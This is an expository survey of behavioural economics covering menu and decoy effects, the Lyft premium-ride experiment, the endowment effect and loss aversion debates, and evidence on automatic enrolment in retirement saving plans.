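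For the remaining participants, Akgün and Gerasimou tried models in which people have a stable ranking but overlook some of the options. These models fit many of the inconsistent choices, but they also fit more of the simulated random ones, which makes a good fit less informative. They can also leave a person's true preferences unclear. For example, someone might pick tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and pick tea when all three are available. She may like tea best but overlook it when the only alternative is juice, or she may like coffee best but overlook it whenever tea is available. Her choices fit both explanations, so a government or a friend couldn't use them to decide which drink to give her.

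### Options that should not matter

Budget experiments change what people can afford. Psychologists and marketing researchers have instead added options to a menu and recorded how demand for the existing ones changes. A rational consumer who prefers a standard kettle to a cheap one may switch to a new luxury kettle, but the new kettle gives her no reason to switch to the cheap one. The corresponding property of demand, which economists call regularity, is that adding a product can reduce demand for existing products but cannot increase it.

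The decoy effect breaks this rule. In many experiments, adding a clearly inferior option makes the option it resembles more popular. For example, a shop might sell more of its standard kettles by adding one that costs the same but boils more slowly, even though nobody should buy the slower one. In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, a product gains share when it becomes the middle option instead of an extreme one, so the luxury kettle would help to sell the standard one.

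Such effects also make preferences harder to measure. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) had 550 participants choose between lotteries from lists and varied which options came in the middle. They argue that people's tendency to choose middle options biases estimates of their underlying attitudes to risk, and they propose a statistical model to separate the two. What people see as the middle can also change. In six studies with 9,377 participants, described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Adding similar choices can change which products look like the middle option*, Marissa Sharif, Elizabeth Webb and Sudeep Bhatia found that participants were more likely to choose an option at the edge of a range when several similar options were crowded there.

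Some of this behaviour may be sensible. A shopper who knows little about electric toothbrushes can reasonably guess that the middle of the range suits an ordinary buyer, because the manufacturer knows its customers. Her choice then depends on the menu because she is using it as information. If the seller were instead manipulating her against her own judgement, we might expect a warning to help, but the evidence for warnings is mixed. *Warnings did not consistently undo the influence of product lineups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports two experiments with toothbrushes and headphones, in which a warning reduced one effect in one laboratory comparison but did not reliably remove the influence of the other options. A rule that only required shops to disclose the tactic might therefore achieve little.

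### A premium ride on Lyft

Laboratory participants often make hypothetical choices between unfamiliar products, so it matters whether the same effects appear among paying customers. *Irregular Demand* (Gennaioli, List and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the ride-hailing company Lyft that covered 7.2 million riders and about 47 million choices. A premium option changed demand for the other rides, but in the opposite direction from the compromise effect.

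*Lyft experiment found a premium ride option shifted some customers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that ran from November 5, 2020 to January 20, 2021. Riders in the control group could choose a Standard ride, a cheaper "Wait & Save" ride with a longer pickup time, or no ride. Other riders could also see "Fast Pass", a more expensive ride with a quick pickup, whenever a driver was near enough. This happened in about a third of their sessions. The researchers randomly varied the markup on Fast Pass and left the other prices alone.

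| | Standard | Wait & Save | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Cannot rise | Cannot rise | Cannot rise |
| Compromise effect | Rises | No gain expected | No gain expected |
| What happened | Fell | Rose | Rose |

The fall in Standard rides is expected, since some riders would upgrade, but the rise in the other two columns violates regularity. The effect grew stronger as the markup increased and as riders saw Fast Pass more often. It also continued in sessions without Fast Pass, where riders assigned the highest markup chose Standard less often, and Wait & Save more often, than riders assigned the lowest.

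Gennaioli and colleagues argue that neither inattention nor sensible inference from the menu can account for this pattern. They propose that a surprisingly high price makes riders pay more attention to prices in general, and that remembering it later has the same effect. The random assignment is strong evidence that Fast Pass caused the shift, but it does not show what riders were thinking. The data also come only from Lyft during the pandemic, when List was its chief economist.

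The result makes it harder to infer riders' welfare from their choices. If a rider takes Standard on the ordinary menu but Wait & Save after seeing Fast Pass, and nothing else about the trip has changed, at least one of those choices is a poor guide to what is best for her. The high price of Fast Pass may have made her too reluctant to spend, or she may have given too little thought to cost when she chose Standard. A regulator would need to know which before deciding whether expensive options on a menu protect customers or mislead them.

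### Consistent mistakes

A participant can get a perfect consistency score and still choose badly. Suppose that in one round of the Dutch experiment the budget buys either 50 points in the blue account or 100 in the red. A participant who puts everything in blue has an even chance of 50 points and otherwise gets nothing. Putting everything in red would have given her the same chance of 100. No attitude to risk justifies her choice, but if she puts everything in blue in every round, her efficiency index is 1, because she behaves exactly like someone who cares only about blue points. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 almost always put everything in the same account.

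Choi and colleagues checked for such errors by adding to the data a mirror image of every choice, with the prices and the amounts in the two accounts swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, someone who cared only about money should have been just as willing to make the mirrored choices. In the expanded data, the participant who fills the blue account when red is cheaper also fills the red account when blue is cheaper, and these two choices contradict each other. Adding the mirrored choices lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

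Even this stricter check can miss a mistake. Someone who always divides the points equally passes both versions, but may be either extremely cautious or using an easy rule to avoid thinking about the prices. The check also relies on the experimenter knowing what each account pays. The buyers in the earlier example, who overvalue every unit of a good by 2 dollars, make purchases that fit a stable utility function at every price. Their efficiency index would be 1 and their money-pump loss zero, even though they miss out on 20 of the 80 dollars of surplus available to them.

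## Coffee mugs and sports cards: the gap between buying and selling prices

The consistency tests check whether a person's choices fit a single ranking. In standard theory that ranking does not depend on what the person owns, except that owning more makes her slightly richer. Someone who prefers a mug to 4 dollars should refuse 4 dollars for her own mug and should also be willing to pay 4 dollars for someone else's. In many experiments, however, people ask far more for an object than they would pay to get it. Richard Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980, and economists still disagree about whether it is a genuine preference or a mistake.

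### The mug experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). The experimenters gave a coffee mug, which cost 6 dollars at the bookstore, to every other student in a Cornell class of 44. All the students examined a mug, then marked on a list of prices whether they would trade at each one. The experimenters used these answers to find the price at which supply equalled demand. They ran four rounds and picked one at random to carry out, so any round could count.

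Seating determined who got a mug, so the owners should not have liked mugs more than the other students did. If all 44 students were ranked by how much they wanted one, the top 22 should end up with the mugs. On average, half of those 22 would already have one, so the other 11 should buy from owners who want theirs less.

| Round | Predicted trades | Actual trades | Median buyer would pay | Median seller would accept |
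|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | $2.75 | $5.25 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| 4 | 11 | 2 | $2.25 | $5.25 |

The students had already practised under the same rules with tokens that the experimenters redeemed for set amounts of cash. In theory, there should have been 11 trades in each of those rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Confusing instructions or the effort of trading are therefore unlikely to explain why so few mugs were traded.

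Another possibility is that students bargained out of habit, with sellers overstating their price and buyers understating theirs. Kahneman and colleagues therefore ran a version in which a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating a value. Theory predicted 14.5 trades, but the students made six.

A further experiment included a third group, the "choosers", who did not own a mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Like the sellers, they would go home with either a mug or money. But the median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up the mug, and little of it from buyers' reluctance to spend. Owners were not asking more because the gift had made them richer, since choosers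 had been given the same options.

### Why the starting point matters

If owning something raises its value to the owner, who ends up with the goods depends on who had them at the start. Jack Knetsch showed this in 1989 by giving some students a mug and others a Swiss chocolate bar, then letting them swap. Of those who started with a mug, 89 percent kept it, while 10 percent of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug. In a class that chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug.

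This result conflicts with a common reading of the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain at no cost, the initial assignment of property does not affect who ends up with it, apart from the effects of wealth. Kahneman and colleagues also tested the theorem with 35 pairs of students. In each pair, one student owned a chocolate bar and the other could offer to buy it. The researchers expected 17.5 sales and observed 7. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* disputes the conclusions drawn from such results. It identifies four possible explanations, and only the one that Kahneman and colleagues favoured contradicts the theorem.

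The implications for efficiency depend on why owners ask for more. Suppose Ann would pay up to $3 for a mug but would want at least $6 to sell it, while Ben would pay up to $5 and want at least $10. Whoever gets the mug first keeps it, because the other's best offer is too low. Neither outcome leaves a trade that Ann and Ben would both accept, so both outcomes count as Pareto efficient by the preferences they act on.

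Now suppose the mug will bring Ann only 3 dollars' worth of enjoyment, and her higher asking price reflects a passing reluctance that she would forget by the next day. Selling it to Ben for 4 dollars would make each of them a dollar better off, so they lose that gain if she refuses. If she really would miss the mug as much as she would miss 6 dollars, refusing loses no gain, but we can't tell from her refusal alone which case we are seeing.

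Kahneman and colleagues called the endowment effect a fundamental characteristic of preferences. They argued that it reduces the number of worthwhile trades, rather than causing people to miss trades that would benefit them.

The gap between buying and selling prices matters when a government must value something that nobody sells. Suppose the residents near a park would pay a total of 1 million dollars to keep it but would want 3 million to give it up, and a developer would gain 2 million by building there. The project would pass a cost-benefit test that used the first figure but fail one that used the second. Governments also have a reason to care how they first distribute things such as pollution permits or airport landing rights, because the endowment effect may lead the firms that receive them to keep them even when others could use them better.

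### Prospect theory and loss aversion

Kahneman and Thaler explained the mug results with an idea from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky, both psychologists, had published in 1979. In the standard theory of choice under risk, people care about their final wealth. In prospect theory, they care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is often what they have now. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, write the value of gaining or losing *x* dollars as

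v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses.

The exponent ρ describes how quickly the effect of extra dollars fades. The number λ is the weight on losses, and a person with λ above 1 is loss averse.

Suppose a person with ρ = 1 and λ = 2 is offered a coin flip that wins 15 dollars or loses 10. The flip pays 2.50 dollars on average, but its value to her is ½ × 15 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −2.50, so she turns it down. She would keep refusing until the prize reached 20 dollars. Someone who cared only about final wealth would have little reason to refuse, because winning 15 dollars or losing 10 makes almost no difference to what most people own.

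The same weight on losses produces an endowment effect. If gaining a mug is worth 3 dollars to her, losing one feels like losing 6 dollars, so 6 dollars is the least she will accept for it. In the mug experiment, sellers valued the mug at 2.3 times what choosers did. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, was similar. They got 2.25 from gambles, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

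Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, the idea that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Together with the value function, this produces a "fourfold pattern". People take risks for unlikely gains, as when they buy lottery tickets, but avoid risk when a gain is likely. They pay to insure against unlikely losses but gamble to escape likely ones.

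These patterns have held up well in questionnaires. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original 1979 questions. The original results replicated for 94 percent of the items, though some effects were weaker. The choices were hypothetical, as in 1979.

Estimates of λ vary more. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At that mean, and with ρ = 1, a person would need a chance of winning about 20 dollars to accept an equal chance of losing 10. Two smaller meta-analyses had reported lower figures, 1.31 for gambles and between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' brand choices.

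Most people may not be loss averse even if the average λ is near 2, especially if researchers mostly study students. Chapman and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin flip to win 10 dollars or lose 12. Anyone with λ above 0.83 should refuse it (again with ρ = 1), yet 60 percent accepted. Only 28 percent of University of Pittsburgh students accepted. Economists surveyed for the study predicted the students' choices almost exactly but expected only 30 percent of the general public to accept.

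A fondness for gambling alone does not explain the public's choices, because only 39 percent preferred a 50 percent chance of winning $15 to a certain $5.90 when they could lose nothing. Using longer series of questions, Chapman and colleagues estimated λ for each person and found that about half of Americans are "loss tolerant", with λ below 1. They suggest that some earlier studies missed these people because the studies included no gambles that lose money on average.

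In their data, loss-tolerant people gambled more, had fewer financial assets and were more likely to have suffered a recent financial shock. These are correlations, but they suggest that a policy designed to protect people from excessive fear of losses would be wrong for a large share of them. Loss aversion was also more common among people with higher cognitive ability, which would be surprising if it were just a failure to work out the odds.

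### Procedures, experience and stakes

Many economists responded to the mug experiments by arguing that people would behave differently with clearer instructions, more practice or more money at stake. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler tested clearer instructions and more practice in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions, and Experimental Procedures for Eliciting Valuations* (2005). They kept participants' decisions anonymous, used worked examples to explain why it was best to state one's true value, and gave paid practice rounds before anyone traded a mug. With these procedures, they found no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

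Kahneman and colleagues had also used practice rounds and a random price but still found a large gap, so it is not obvious which part of the new procedure eliminated it. The training may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have taught participants to treat the mug like an item in an exercise. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs. But they found one for lottery tickets, which suggests that misunderstanding the task does not fully explain the gap.

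The Cornell students did not learn to trade more over four rounds, but an hour in a classroom gave them far less practice than professional traders have. To study people who trade for a living, John List ran an experiment at a sports card show, reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave each participant one of two pieces of sports memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45 percent of professional dealers did, compared with about 23 percent of ordinary visitors. Among the visitors, those who traded often were more willing to swap.

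This might only mean that dealers think of memorabilia as stock. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted no endowment effect for goods held for resale, since a shopkeeper does not feel the sale of a pair of shoes as a loss. List's next study, *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), tested this with mugs and chocolate bars at a card market. Ordinary visitors mostly kept whatever they had received, while dealers swapped about as often as standard theory predicts. The dealers' experience with cards appeared to carry over to goods they did not deal in.

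It is also possible that people who part with things easily are more likely to become dealers. List later tried to rule this out by encouraging randomly chosen collectors to trade more, and reported in 2011 that the extra experience reduced the effect. In his 2020 literature review, *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, he concludes that later studies support some of the 1990 paper's findings and refute others.

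The learning defence is therefore strongest for people who trade often and see the results quickly. A card dealer may make dozens of trades in a weekend, but most households sell a home only a few times and may forget what they learned from one sale before the next.

The evidence on stakes is less encouraging for the standard model. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi four kinds of reasoning problems that people often get wrong. Some students could earn more than a month's income for good answers. They spent about 40 percent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. This shows that large rewards do not generally eliminate errors, but the study did not test loss aversion or the endowment effect, so it does not show whether large rewards would change the gap between buying and selling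 prices for mugs.

### Risk or complexity?

The defences so far treat loss aversion as an error that people can unlearn. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, agrees that it is largely an error but argues that the cause has little to do with losses or risk. In his account, gambles are hard to value, so people use rough shortcuts instead of working out what they want.

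He tested this by removing the risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it would pay out the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is 22.50 dollars for certain. Whatever their feelings about risk, participants had no good reason to value this mirror at anything but 22.50 dollars.

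The participants nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors, and apparent loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. To measure apparent loss aversion, Oprea offered a mirror in which half the boxes subtracted 10 dollars and half added some larger amount. This mirror always pays more than nothing, so everyone should accept it, yet many people refused unless the added amount was much larger, as if they might lose. People who made bigger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from average payoffs when valuing lotteries (the correlation was 0.68).

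Oprea concludes that policymakers should not treat these patterns as people's true tastes. Suppose a family pays 200 dollars to insure against an unlikely loss with an expected cost of 100 dollars. The policy may be worth it if the family really dislikes losses that much. But if the family relied on a mental shortcut, it may be wasting money, and a clear statement of the odds and costs might help it more than a subsidy. Enke and Shubatt (2023) find that complexity makes choices between lotteries much noisier and can make people look more averse to risk than they are.

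Critics replied that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and found that 75 percent had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave answers such as valuing a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars above a 90 percent chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

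Careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between 0 and 25 dollars will choose 12.50 on average. That is too much for a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars, which pays 2.50 on average, and too little for a 90 percent chance, which pays 22.50. If a fifth of participants answered at random and everyone else gave the exact average payoff, the mean valuations would be 4.50 and 20.50 dollars, as if people had overweighted the small probability and underweighted the large one, but the median valuations would still be correct.

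The choice between means and medians became central to the dispute. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that even participants who made no comprehension errors misvalued mirrors on average, in the direction that prospect theory predicts for lotteries, and that the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained. He argued that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along, and that the median hides the many who still misvalued mirrors. This is a fair point about the median, but the mean cannot settle the matter either, because a minority of random answers can shift it, as the example above shows.

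A simpler experiment avoids the problem by asking people to choose between a sure amount and either a lottery or a mirror. Random answers then push the results towards an even split, which would hide the pattern instead of creating it. Data Colada reports that in George Wu's 2025 test of this kind, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

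Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, compared risky and riskless tasks with more than 4,000 participants. They studied two patterns other than loss aversion, namely aversion to small risks and a tendency for preferences to change when all the probabilities shrink in the same proportion. When people understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, both patterns became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the risky ones. This result counts against Oprea's broader conclusion but does not test loss aversion directly. They also warn that checks for misunderstanding miss a substantial share of the choices people could improve, so a choice that passes such a check may still not reflect true preferences.

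Some of the disagreement is about what prospect theory was meant to do. Wakker's *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025) argues that Oprea's findings support the theory, because Kahneman and Tversky never presented these patterns as rational or as limited to risk. In 1979 they wrote that departures from the standard theory "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* also denies that his paper rejects prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

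The theory may need revising even as a description of behaviour. In September 2026, Charles Sprenger presented an experiment he ran with Camila Farres and Ted O'Donoghue on lotteries that pay either a prize or nothing. According to the abstract in Roth (2026), in *Psychology and Economics at Stanford SITE*, people's choices depended mainly on how the two options' probabilities compared and much less on how large they were, a pattern that existing behavioural models do not predict.

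## Retirement saving and default enrolment

Workers often stay with whatever pension arrangement they start with, much as students who received a mug mostly kept it. That starting arrangement is the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Much of the evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Workers choose what percentage of their pay to contribute and how to invest it, and they usually pay income tax only when they take the money out.

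Suppose Nina earns 40,000 dollars a year and wants to put 6 percent of her pay into her retirement plan. Her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, up to 6 percent of her pay, so she would contribute 2,400 dollars a year and receive a match of 1,200. If her default rate were zero, she would lose 100 dollars of match every month until she changed it, which takes a form or a phone call. A rational saver would change it almost at once and end up at 6 percent whatever the default was. The default should matter only for people who gain very little by changing it, such as someone who barely prefers 4 percent to a default of 3 percent.

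### A new default at one company

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied default enrolment at a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1, 1998, new employees had to sign up for the company's 401(k) plan. After that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. By default, they contributed 3 percent of their pay, all of it invested in a money market fund, which is very safe but has low returns. Workers in both groups could choose any contribution rate from 1 to 15 percent and invest in the same funds, and the employer's matching contribution did not change. Economists call this kind of change a nudge, because it alters how options are presented but leaves the options and their prices essentially the same.

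The table compares people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months.

| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Employees participating | 37% | 86% |
| Participants contributing exactly 3% of pay | 11% | 76% |
| Participants' average contribution | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

The company had also stopped making employees wait a year before joining, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference to participation. Automatic enrolment had the largest effect on groups that had rarely signed up. Participation rose from 22 to 81 percent among black employees, from 43 to 88 percent among white employees, and from 13 to 80 percent in the lowest pay group.

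Of the employees enrolled automatically, 61 percent had kept both the 3 percent rate and the money market fund. Only 1 percent of earlier hires had that combination. Earlier hires put about 70 percent of their contributions into shares, compared with 16 percent for those enrolled automatically.

Total saving, roughly measured by multiplying participation by the average contribution, rose from about 2.7 percent to about 3.8 percent of pay per employee. Saving rose much less than participation, partly because the default led some people to contribute less than they otherwise would have. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees contributed 3 percent but would have joined at a different rate without the default.

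### Why people stay at the default

Several explanations fit these figures. Workers may stay with the default because changing it involves paperwork, or because finding the right rate takes time and thought. They may intend to change it but procrastinate, or they may not be paying attention. Some may take the default as advice from their employer. Others may use it as an anchor, a starting number from which they adjust too little. Loss aversion could also contribute, if workers see any contribution above the default as a loss of take-home pay.

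There is good evidence that procrastination keeps people from signing up. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 survey at a large American employer in which 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little. Although 24 percent planned to save more soon, only 3 percent did. Another employer at first required new staff to choose a contribution rate by a deadline, with zero allowed, and later let them sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline. Without it, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level.

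At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 15 percent of automatically enrolled workers opted out in the first month, and participation then stayed roughly constant. If procrastination were also keeping workers in the plan who would rather spend the money, we would expect them to drop out gradually.

Making the decision easier can also raise participation. Beshears and colleagues report that when two firms let employees who had not joined tick a box for a preselected contribution rate and investment, participation among them rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent match did. After further experiments to separate the causes,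 they attributed most of the effect to the mental effort of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

Madrian and Shea found evidence that some employees treated the default investment as advice. Some employees hired before automatic enrolment began did not join the plan until afterwards. They still had to choose their own investments, so inertia could not have put them in the default money market fund. Yet they were much more likely to choose it than colleagues who had joined earlier. The most likely reason is that they had heard about the new default and took it as a recommendation.

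Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, distinguishes switching costs from anchoring and loss aversion by looking at what happens when an employer raises the default contribution rate. Suppose a worker would ideally contribute 1 percent of her pay. At a default of 3 percent, she may decide that switching is not worth the trouble. At 6 percent, the default is further from what she wants, so she may switch to 1 percent. If switching has a fixed cost, a higher default should therefore lead some people to make very low contributions. Anchoring predicts the opposite, since a higher anchor should pull contributions up. So does loss aversion, because contributions of 4 or 5 percent no longer feel like losses once the default is 6 percent.

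Choukhmane studied 101 American plans that raised their defaults and found the pattern that switching costs predict. When the default rose by 3 percentage points, participation fell by about 1.5 points, and the share of workers contributing something, but less than the old default, rose by about 3 points. These workers must have noticed the default, so complete inattention cannot explain everyone's behavior. However, the effort of paying attention is also a switching cost, and the test cannot separate it from the effort of filling in a form. Some workers may still anchor on the default or treat it as advice, but these effects are too weak to reverse the pattern.

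### Using inertia to raise contributions

If a low default holds some workers back, an employer can use the same inertia to raise their saving. In Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan, workers agree to save part of each future pay rise. They give up nothing when they agree, their take-home pay never falls, and inertia keeps them in the plan. In the first trial, published in 2004, 78 percent of the workers offered the plan joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

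Those workers had volunteered, so some might have saved more anyway. Employers later made annual increases the default. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) cites early research in which this raised take-up from about 25 to about 85 percent, but that research mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In the paper's sample of 21 firms, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 percent accepted the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

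Higher pension contributions do not necessarily raise total saving, because people may save less elsewhere. Raj Chetty and colleagues studied this in 2014 using records covering the population of Denmark. They classified about 15 percent of people as active savers, who responded to tax subsidies for pensions mainly by moving money between accounts. As a result, each dollar the government spent on subsidies raised total saving by only about one cent. The other 85 percent were passive savers, who ignored the subsidies but saved more when contributions were automatic. According to Choi and colleagues, the Danish study estimated that people offset 30 percent of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more.

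The Danish evidence counts strongly against the idea that savers continually adjust towards a preferred level of total saving. It applies less to 401(k) plans, where workers can opt out, change their contribution rate and often withdraw the money when they leave the job.

### What remains after several years

Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that, in simulations, automatic enrolment could lower total 401(k) saving within a few years if workers stayed at a low default.

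Choukhmane's data cover more firms and a longer period. A 2019 version of the paper compares workers hired in the year before and the year after 34 American firms introduced automatic enrolment at 3 percent of pay. After one year, the median worker who had to sign up had contributed nothing, while the median automatically enrolled worker had contributed about 3 percent of a year's salary. After three years, the two medians were about the same, because the workers who had started late chose higher rates. The automatically enrolled group was still ahead only among people who saved little, for example at the 25th percentile of total contributions.

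This catching up partly supports the view that savers are rational. Someone who contributes nothing in her first year and 6 percent in her second receives about the same total match as someone who contributes 3 percent in both. Delay therefore costs her much less than a single year's figures suggest. Earlier researchers had concluded that workers behaved as if opting out cost them thousands of dollars, which is hard to believe when opting out only requires a short form. Choukhmane's model, which allows people to make up missed contributions later, explains the same inertia with a cost of about 250 dollars. This argument does not apply to Nina, who wants to contribute 6 percent every year. She cannot recover the match she misses because the employer matches nothing above that rate.

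Workers who have been automatically enrolled may also save less in their next job. The British government introduced automatic enrolment in stages, starting with large employers, so some people moved from a firm that had it to one that did not. Choukhmane finds that these people were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension than colleagues who had not been automatically enrolled before. They may have joined less often partly because they already had more savings. Some were probably also waiting for the new employer to enrol them, since the gap was larger where the employer was due to start automatic enrolment within a year. There was no such gap for people who moved to another firm with automatic enrolment.

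Choi and colleagues describe two further losses when people change jobs. Employees who leave early often forfeit some of their employer's contributions, because many plans let workers keep these only after a certain number of years, when the contributions "vest". Many people also cash out their accounts.

To combine these effects, the researchers calculate the constant contribution rate that would have produced the amount left at the end of the job. Suppose a worker contributes 3 percent of her pay for two years with a 50 percent match. Ignoring interest, her account then holds 9 percent of a year's pay. If she leaves before the match vests, 6 percent remains, and if she cashes out 40 percent of that, 3.6 percent remains. Contributing 1.8 percent a year with no match and no withdrawals would have left her with the same amount.

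Beshears and colleagues report that the estimated benefit for the four firms in the study that introduced automatic enrolment alone fell as the researchers took more factors into account.

| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving (percentage points of pay) |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| The same, minus forfeited employer contributions | 1.5 |
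| The same, minus withdrawals as well | 0.6 |

Withdrawals account for the largest drop. Employees took out 42 percent of the money in their accounts when they left their jobs. During the study period, an employer could also close an account holding less than 1,000 dollars and send the worker a cheque without asking. Adding annual increases to existing automatic enrolment raised saving by only another 0.2 points at the two firms that tried it.

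The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because Choi and colleagues studied only nine firms, where between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years, and assumed that people repeat the same behaviour in every later job. But withdrawals also occur outside these firms. In a larger data set of more than 2 million participants, 40 percent of departing workers cashed out everything. Beshears and colleagues point out that a withdrawal may be worthwhile for someone who needs money between jobs. They suggest that governments consider restricting withdrawals while helping workers to build separate emergency savings.

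### Do enrolled workers borrow more?

Automatic enrolment would do little for people's finances if they borrowed to replace the lost take-home pay. Beshears and colleagues first looked for this among civilian employees of the US Army, whose pension plan began automatically enrolling new staff at 3 percent of pay. After four years, automatic enrolment had raised their total contributions by 4.1 percent of a year's salary. They found no significant change in credit scores or most kinds of debt.

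A much larger British study, *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024), did find extra borrowing. The government had randomly assigned start dates for automatic enrolment to about 160,000 employers with 2 to 29 workers, so the study could compare otherwise similar employees. Over the first 41 months, each month of enrolment added 33 to 39 pounds to the average worker's pension savings and 7 pounds to unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. By the end, this came to roughly 1,350 to 1,600 pounds of extra savings and 290 pounds of extra debt.

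Borrowing therefore offset about a fifth of the new saving. This is consistent with the Army results, which were too imprecise to rule out an increase in borrowing of that size. Enrolled workers in Britain also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which adds a house as well as a debt, and they defaulted on fewer loans. Enrolment does not seem to have pushed most of them into financial trouble.

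### Which default is best for savers?

If a worker saves 3 percent when that is the default and 6 percent when that is the default, her choices don't show which rate is better for her. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, therefore estimated the welfare effects of different defaults under each of four possible explanations for why workers keep them: opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. Their model matched new employees' tendency to keep the default only if people acted as if opting out cost about 2,000 dollars on average.

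Whether making workers choose a rate helps them depends on how much of that sum is a real cost. Suppose a worker would gain 600 dollars by moving to another rate. If choosing one really costs her 2,000 dollars' worth of time and worry, an employer who makes her choose leaves her 1,400 dollars worse off. If she is only putting off a task that would cost her 50 dollars, being made to choose leaves her 550 dollars better off.

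In a 2018 draft, Goldin and Reck estimate that employers should encourage active choices if less than 6 to 9 percent of the apparent cost of opting out, or about 120 to 180 dollars, is real. Otherwise, the best default is the one the fewest people will leave.

Anchoring creates a different difficulty. In the model of Bernheim and colleagues, a high default makes a worker act as if she were more patient and cared more about retirement. If neither default is neutral, it is unclear which of her choices to trust. Their welfare criterion counts a change as an improvement only if it is one in every choice situation that counts as relevant, so in such cases it may not rank the two defaults.

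Bernheim and colleagues found fairly robust support for setting the default contribution rate at either the highest rate the employer matches or zero. A zero default means that workers have to sign up, as they did before 1998 at the company Madrian and Shea studied. In the many American plans where the employer matches contributions up to 6 percent, the usual 3 percent default is neither of these.

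The results in Choukhmane's 2019 version are also mixed. Tax relief and the match already encourage people to put off spending until retirement. In the model, letting workers sign up for themselves is therefore better if the government accepts their own degree of patience and has no special concern for the poor. Automatic enrolment is better if the government is more patient than the workers or gives extra weight to people on low incomes, and the best default is then close to the highest matched contribution rate.

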